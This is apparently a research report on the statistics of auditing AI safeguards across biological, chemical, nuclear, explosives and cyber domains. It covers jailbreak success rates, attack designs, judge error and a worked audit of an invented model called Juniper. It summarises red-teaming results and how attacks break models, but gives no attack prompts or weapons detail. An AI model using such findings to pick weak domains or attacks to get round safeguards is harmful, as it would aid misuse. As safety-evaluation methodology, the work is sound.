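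Cisco tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single-turn attacks to 11.16% with multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 (increases of 1.7 and 2.5 in log-odds). It rose by more than 54 percentage points for one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but fell for all three Amazon Nova models. No single correction could therefore convert one kind of score into the other. If the effect varies across domains as it does across models, the choice of attack type could also change which domain looks weaker.

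A crossed design, which tries every attack with every request on every model, can show whether a gap between domains depends on the choice of attacks. AIMS's *h4rm3l*, a dataset hosted by a Stanford lab, crosses 6 models with 113 attacks and 50 harmful requests. An auditor who did the same with chemistry and biology requests could calculate the gap between domains separately for each attack. If most attacks gave a gap in the same direction, the choice of attacks would matter little. If the gap came from a handful of related attacks, the auditor could report that instead of a weakness in the whole domain.

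#### Requests that experts have matched

Experts could also rate each request for how specific it is and how much harm a good answer could do, then pair each chemistry request with a biology request that has the same ratings. They would first have to set aside ambiguous requests. These are common enough in older benchmarks that FAR.AI built *ClearHarm*, a new set of harmful requests, partly to avoid them.

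Few people are qualified to rate the severity of both chemistry and biology requests. A chemist's "severe" may not mean the same as a biologist's, and a shared scale with written examples can only partly fix that. The most dangerous biology requests may have no equivalent in chemistry, because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person. Leaving those requests out would make the comparison fairer, but they are the ones biology safeguards exist to stop.

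Errors in the ratings also distort the match, as errors in strictness scores do in a DIF analysis. Suppose biology requests have an average severity of 7 out of 10 and chemistry requests an average of 5, and that 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in severity. If a biology request and a chemistry request are both rated 6, the best estimate of true severity is 7 + 0.6 × (6 − 7), or 6.4, for the biology request and 5.6 for the chemistry request, so the matched pair still differs in estimated severity. More raters would shrink the difference.

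Some requests belong to both domains. Ricin and saxitoxin are poisons made by living things, and both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover them. Requests about such toxins could serve as shared questions in both tests. But they are probably not typical of either domain, and a model's biology filter may catch them but not most chemistry requests.

#### A panel of models

The alignment of Gray Swan's scores used a panel of models as its anchor. This method requires no judgement about which requests are equally severe, and an auditor can apply it to any two tests that the same models have taken. However, like differential item functioning (DIF), it can reveal only relative unevenness.

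Including one model with no safeguards would be useful. Suppose its answers counted as breaks on 90% of the chemistry requests and 60% of the biology requests, because it knows less biology or the judge is stricter there. Dividing Astra's break rates by these figures would give 1.6% for chemistry and 4.8% for biology, making its biology rate about three times its chemistry rate instead of twice. SecureBio had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biology safeguards, so developers can evidently provide one.

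This removes differences in the model's knowledge and the judge's strictness, but not in how easy the requests are to recognise as harmful, because a model without safeguards doesn't screen requests for harm.

None of these anchors is good enough alone, but they fail for different reasons. A panel can't reveal a weakness that all its members share. Matched requests can, but unlike the panel, they depend on experts' opinions. If Astra looked weak in biology by every method, its safeguards would be a much more likely explanation than the test.

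### Success rates from different studies

Comparing a chemistry rate from one study with a biology rate from another is harder still. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity. Even scores with the same name often measure different things. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, for example, Stanford's HELM leaderboard sends the 400 HarmBench requests to models directly and scores the answers with its own classifier. The original HarmBench study disguised the requests with 16 attack methods and used a different classifier.

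Break rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's November contest had a break rate of 2.8%, with each message from a participant counted as one attempt. A ten-message conversation that ends in a break is therefore one success in ten attempts, while a study that counted the whole conversation as one attempt would record a 100% success rate.

Then there is the effort that a tester puts into tuning. Maple and colleagues ran one attack method on Mistral 7B with 36 different settings. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average was only 16%, and every request broke under at least one setting. They suggest reporting how far the best result is from the average,

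variant sensitivity = (best − average) / best,

along with union coverage, the share of requests that break under at least one setting. For this attack the sensitivity is 0.80 and the coverage is 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a harder target, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, the average was 2.7% and the coverage was 43%.

A biology team that tuned this attack carefully and a chemistry team that picked a setting at random could therefore report rates that differ fivefold on a model whose safeguards are equally strong in both domains. A single study can also produce a false gap if the tester tunes the attacks on biology requests and reuses them in chemistry. Union coverage can only rise as a tester adds settings, so comparing it between two domains makes sense only if the tester used the same number of settings in both.

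Two studies may also have tested different safeguards under the same model name. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra differed greatly depending on which safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results for each major way they offer a model. It also recommends shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which safeguards block harmless requests. Following the same recommendations for chemistry would remove several differences between studies, but the biology and chemistry requests would still differ.

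### Stitching many benchmarks together

The research group Epoch AI puts general ability benchmarks on one scale for its Capabilities Index. It gives each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as item response theory does for single questions. No model needs to have been tested on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark and models B and C on another, B's scores link the two.

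This works for ability because a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at others. Safety results are less consistent across tests. In the study of 192 models, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between safety benchmarks. A stitched scale would treat most of the rest as error, including any real difference between a model's chemistry and biology safeguards. An auditor could still look for that difference by checking whether a model did worse on several chemistry benchmarks from different testers than its single score predicted.

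An index avoids the problem of linking scores by combining them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces one that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common jailbreaks. The index measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. That may help a customer choose a model, but a combined score can hide a weak domain, just as an average success rate can.

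## A worked audit of one model across five domains

A developer hires an auditor to find out whether the safeguards on its new model, Juniper, hold evenly. Juniper, the comparison models and all their results are invented, so the numbers only illustrate the method.

### Designing the test

The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

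The auditor sets the objective by defining what the attack success rate should measure. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as a success, which harmful requests the test should represent and what the attacker can do. The auditor uses the same definitions in every domain. An attack succeeds, or "breaks" the model, if the answer contains at least half of the harmful details on an expert's checklist. The test represents requests for specific technical help with causing serious harm. The attacker gets one attempt at each request through the public service.

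The test has four parts:

- Experts write 430 harmful requests in each of the five domains, matched across domains for severity and level of detail.
- Each harmful request has a benign counterpart on a similar subject, to measure over-refusal.
- Software assigns each of ten attacks at random to 43 requests in every domain, so no domain faces a stronger set of attacks.
- Eleven comparison models receive the same requests and attacks as Juniper. They provide a second check in case the experts matched the requests badly.

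Each of the 12 models answers every harmful request twice, once in plain form and once under attack, and every benign counterpart once. That makes 77,400 answers. The auditor collects them all within two days to avoid mistaking a filter update for a difference between domains.

A language model judges the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics on raw judge scores. False alarms distort the results most when breaks are rare, so in each domain people review every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many breaks the judge missed.

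More than one person should label each answer. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 17 annotators agreed well overall but less well about Claude Sonnet 3.5 than about the other three models. The UK AI Security Institute has published statistical models that estimate a judge's reliability and the main result together, so the final margins of error include uncertainty about the judge.

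### How many requests each domain needs

The number of requests depends on the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. For two break rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each domain needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 5% and 10%, *n* = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

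Existing tests such as HarmBench and FAR.AI's have far fewer requests per domain. With FAR.AI's 72 requests, a tester could reliably tell a 5% rate from a higher one only if the higher rate was about 20% or more. SoSBench has 500 requests per field, so larger sets are feasible.

Even 430 requests per domain are too few to compare every domain with every other. There are ten pairs of domains, so detecting the same difference while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% takes about 730 requests per domain.

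A domain with no breaks also needs a margin of error. A model with a true break rate of 4% would withstand all 72 independent requests about 5% of the time, so zero breaks in 72 requests can't rule out a 4% rate. The usual formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when there are no breaks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are easy to calculate and still work when there are no breaks.

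### Why repeated runs are not new requests

Suppose the auditor could afford only 43 chemistry requests and ran each one ten times. That also makes 430 attempts, but runs of one request tend to give similar results. With *n* requests, *k* runs of each and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same request, the attempts are worth about as much as

*nk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent requests. If ρ is 0.5, the 430 attempts are worth only 78 requests. No number of extra runs could raise that above 86.

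*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring the first, which an auditor can estimate as precisely as they like by adding runs. The second matters more here because Juniper's users won't limit themselves to the auditor's requests.

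Repeating a question also adds more information on some tests than on others. NIST's *New Report* compares two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than individual logic questions, so repeating a table question adds less information.

An auditor who repeats requests has to group the repeats of each prompt in the analysis. *PersistBench* (2026) calculates its intervals by resampling whole prompts, each with all its answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) instead adds a term for each prompt to its statistical model. It also helps to check that each repeat produces a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked AI judges to score the same answers again, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially copies of a stored response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

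### Separating Juniper's weakness from a hard domain

The auditor analyses the attacked requests with a hierarchical logistic model:

log odds of a break = average + model + domain + (model × domain) + request + attack.

The model term measures how easy a model is to break in general, and the domain term measures how easily models break in a given domain. The request and attack terms account for some requests and attacks being more effective than others. The model-by-domain interaction shows whether Juniper is weaker or stronger in a domain than the other terms predict.

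The interaction result bears most directly on evenness. Juniper may be strong overall because it is generally strict, and cyber may have a high break rate because the attacks are easy or the judge is overly sensitive. Neither would affect the interaction if it applied equally to every model.

Real models have such interactions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology queries than other models, and attributed this to Anthropic's classifiers. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues found that a model's overall refusal rate poorly predicted its refusal rate in any one area of protein design.

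Juniper's results under attack are as follows, after correction for the judge's errors:

| Domain | Breaks out of 430 | Break rate (95% interval) | Typical comparison model | Expected for Juniper | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 9 | 2.1% (1.1–3.9%) | 4% | 3.2% | −0.44 |
| Chemical | 52 | 12.1% (9.3–15.5%) | 8% | 6.5% | +0.68 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 17 | 4.0% (2.5–6.2%) | 6% | 4.9% | −0.21 |
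| Explosives | 39 | 9.1% (6.7–12.2%) | 12% | 9.8% | −0.09 |
| Cyber | 56 | 13.0% (10.2–16.5%) | 15% | 12.4% | +0.06 |

Averaged across the five domains, Juniper's log-odds of breaking are 0.22 lower than the typical comparison model's. The typical break rate in chemistry is 8%, and lowering its log-odds by 0.22 gives an expected rate of 6.5% for Juniper. Juniper's actual rate was 12.1%, which is 0.68 higher in log-odds, so its odds of breaking in chemistry are about twice what its overall strength predicts. Cyber has the highest break rate, but that rate is almost exactly as expected.

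Published statistical models of this kind often leave out a term an auditor needs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for hierarchical analysis. Its example with two AI models gives each one its own score in coding and in reasoning, but has no shared term for how hard each domain is. A low coding score could therefore mean that the AI model is bad at coding or that the questions are hard. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) analyses attack success with terms for 363 prompts and 18 raters. It tests whether the effect of harm category changes with language, but not whether it changes with the AI model.

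### Where the error comes from

The chemistry interaction might have been different with other requests, attacks or judges. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each of these choices affects the result. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) divides the analysis into two steps. A G-study estimates how much variation comes from each source, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

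Suppose the G-study gives these variances on the log-odds scale:

| Source of variation | Variance | Number in the audit | Error in the chemistry interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strength of models | 1.00 | – | none |
| Overall difficulty of domains | 0.33 | – | none |
| Model-by-domain interaction | 0.16 | – | none (this is the signal) |
| Changes in the interaction between attacks | 0.30 | 10 attacks | 0.030 |
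| Changes in the interaction between judges | 0.02 | 1 judge | 0.020 |
| Requests and chance | 9.9 | 430 requests | 0.023 |

The auditor divides each of the last three variances by the number of attacks, judges or requests. The total error variance is 0.073, so the standard error of the chemistry interaction is 0.27. The auditor does not divide by the number of domains because the audit is about these five in particular, not a larger set they were sampled from.

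Reliability is the share of the variation in measured interactions that is real, which here is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.073), or 0.69. The D-study compares ways to raise it:

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| As run | 0.69 |
| 860 requests per domain | 0.72 |
| A second judge | 0.72 |
| Unlimited requests | 0.76 |
| 43 attacks, each on 10 requests per domain | 0.76 |
| 43 attacks and a second judge | 0.80 |

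Spreading the same 430 requests over 43 attacks would help as much as having unlimited requests with the first ten, provided the additional attacks are just as varied. Small variations on the same ideas would add much less.

Real evaluations have similar limits. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, in which each model works through software that gives it tools. Most of the benchmarks it examined in detail included only two or three kinds of this software. Even adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

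Anand found a similar limit for judges that score the quality of answers. On the benchmark MT-Bench, one judge drawn from six current models could not reach a reliability of 0.8, however many questions were used. The limit on reliability rose to 0.99 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Such comparisons would not suit this audit, because choosing the more harmful of two answers does not show whether either one is a break.

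Which errors matter also depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the judge is equally lenient about every model's chemistry answers, the chemistry interaction stays the same, but Juniper's chemistry break rate comes out too low. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls error that affects comparisons relative error, and error that affects the score itself absolute error. An auditor checking Juniper against a fixed maximum break rate has to account for both.

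### Shrinking the estimates

The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large, because it is partly the largest by luck. A hierarchical model corrects for this by pulling each interaction towards zero, with a stronger pull on the less precise ones. This is called shrinkage. The share of the estimate that remains is approximately

real variance / (real variance + error variance),

which for chemistry is the reliability, 0.69. The interaction shrinks from 0.68 to 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.91. The estimated chemistry break rate falls from 12.1% to 10.0%.

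Biology had only nine breaks, so its interaction shrinks more, from −0.44 to −0.25, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.28. The interval includes zero, and the comparison models are also hard to break in biology, so Juniper's low break rate there may be no better than its overall strength predicts.

Shrinkage reduces estimates more when an audit is small. If the auditor had used 43 requests per domain and found the same chemistry interaction of 0.68, it would have shrunk to about 0.25. Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models partly because they remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. But with so little data, the estimates depend heavily on how large the auditor assumes the interactions usually are. In their examples, Luettgau and colleagues start by assuming that differences between domains are small, with a typical spread of 0.1 or less. They had hundreds or thousands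 of questions per benchmark, which was enough data to outweigh that assumption. In Juniper's audit, fixing the spread of interactions at 0.1 instead of 0.4 would shrink the chemistry result to 0.08.

The auditor should also decide in advance what counts as even. Luettgau and colleagues treat two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Under that rule, collecting less data can make a finding of equivalence more likely, because it makes the wider interval wider. A fixed margin is safer. Suppose the auditor requires the whole interval for a domain's interaction to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the odds within a factor of about 1.6 of the expected value. Only cyber passes, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.48. Explosives narrowly fails, at −0.51 to 0.39.

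### Four ways to report unevenness

The auditor now has to report how uneven Juniper's safeguards are. The table compares Juniper with Rowan, one of the eleven comparison models. The time ratio is the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak in the hardest domain divided by the time needed in the easiest.

| Measure | Juniper | Rowan | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of break rates | 10.9 points | 15.6 points | Rowan |
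| Break rate in the worst domain | 13.0% | 23.7% | Rowan |
| Spread of interactions (standard deviation) | 0.42 | 0.20 | Juniper |
| Cost ratio | 24 hours / 2 hours = 12 | 3 hours / 1 hour = 3 | Juniper |

The measures disagree because Rowan is weaker than Juniper in almost every domain, in roughly the pattern typical of the comparison models. Rowan's break rates range from 8.1% in biology to 23.7% in cyber. Juniper's are lower in four domains and about the same in chemistry (12.1% compared with Rowan's 10.5%), so most customers would be safer with Juniper even though its interactions vary more.

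A developer could also improve its scores on two of these measures by making a model less safe. Weakening Juniper's biology safeguards until they took six hours to break would cut its cost ratio from 12 to 3. Weakening them modestly would bring the biology interaction closer to zero.

With this design, a perfectly even model would show a spread of about 0.33 from error alone, so Juniper's 0.42 is weak evidence of unevenness. The chemistry result is stronger evidence because it concerns one domain and has its own interval. The cost ratio comes from a single search in each domain, and if the experts had failed to break the biology safeguards, the audit could have given only a lower limit for it.

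For these reasons the auditor should report the break rate and cost in each domain, starting with the worst, and use the interactions to explain them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues that summarizing safety in a single number loses important information, because refusal and compliance are separate dimensions. The report on Juniper should therefore also include its refusal rates on the benign counterparts, which were 3.0% in chemistry, 6.0% in cyber and 14.0% in biology.

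### Does Juniper pass?

Suppose the developer agreed before the test that the break rate should be below 10% in every domain. Biology and the radiological and nuclear domain pass because their whole intervals are below 10%. Cyber fails because its whole interval is above 10%. The intervals for chemistry and explosives include 10%, so both domains fail if the developer must show that the rate is below the limit, but pass if the auditor must show that it is above.

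Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about capability thresholds, where a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%. A close case can take a lot of data to settle. If the observed rate in explosives stayed at 9.1%, the auditor would need about 3,700 requests to bring the whole interval below 10%.

People also disagree about whether every domain should have the same limit. FAR.AI thinks all domains should at least meet a shared minimum, which it sets in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. An attacker can choose the weakest domain, and strong safeguards in biology don't stop someone who wants help with a chemical weapon. The standard also appears achievable, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

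The developers' own frameworks start from a different principle. OpenAI and Anthropic add safeguards in a domain when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous there, so protection need not be equal. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate brief on safeguards against biological misuse. In its technical report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum also describes early efforts to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. A simple version of such an estimate is

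expected harm = number of attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to an attack × damage.

If a biological attack would do 100 times as much damage as a chemical one and the other factors were equal, a 10% limit in both domains would leave 100 times as much expected harm in biology. Equalizing the expected harm would require lowering the biology limit to 0.1%. On this view, equal limits give the most dangerous domain too little protection.

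Supporters of a common standard can reply that nobody knows these factors well. Estimates of damage could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a developer that underestimates its model's abilities will add safeguards too late. A common minimum also lets a developer protect biology more strongly.

Only some attackers are likely to switch to the domain with the weakest safeguards. Someone who wants to kill many people might switch from biology to chemistry or explosives if the model is easier to break there. A ransomware gang is unlikely to switch to nerve agents just because Juniper's cyber safeguards improved. The case for a common minimum is therefore stronger among the weapons domains than between weapons and cyber.

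Stricter safeguards would also affect legitimate users more in cyber than in chemistry. Suppose the developer made Juniper stricter without improving its ability to recognise harmful requests. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, signal detection theory predicts that cutting the chemistry break rate to 10% would raise refusals of the benign counterparts from 3.0% to 3.9%. The same limit in cyber would raise them from 6.0% to 8.2%, and far more people have legitimate questions about computer security. A developer could therefore reasonably accept a higher break rate in cyber, though not if the model could help an amateur shut down a hospital or a power grid.

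NIST's statistical report doesn't resolve this dispute, because it covers how to measure performance, not how safe a model should be. For Juniper, the two positions lead to different decisions about cyber, but under both, chemistry needs attention. Chemical misuse can cause severe harm, Juniper is probably weaker in chemistry than its overall strength predicts, and stricter safeguards there would inconvenience few legitimate users.

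The chemistry interval only just excludes zero, so the auditor should repeat the test with 43 attacks before the developer spends months on a new classifier. A new comparison of Juniper with the other models would have to cover all five domains, but would need no more attempts than the first audit. GovAI says evaluations before release inform both the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. While the auditor repeats the test, the developer could release Juniper but limit its advanced chemistry help to vetted users.
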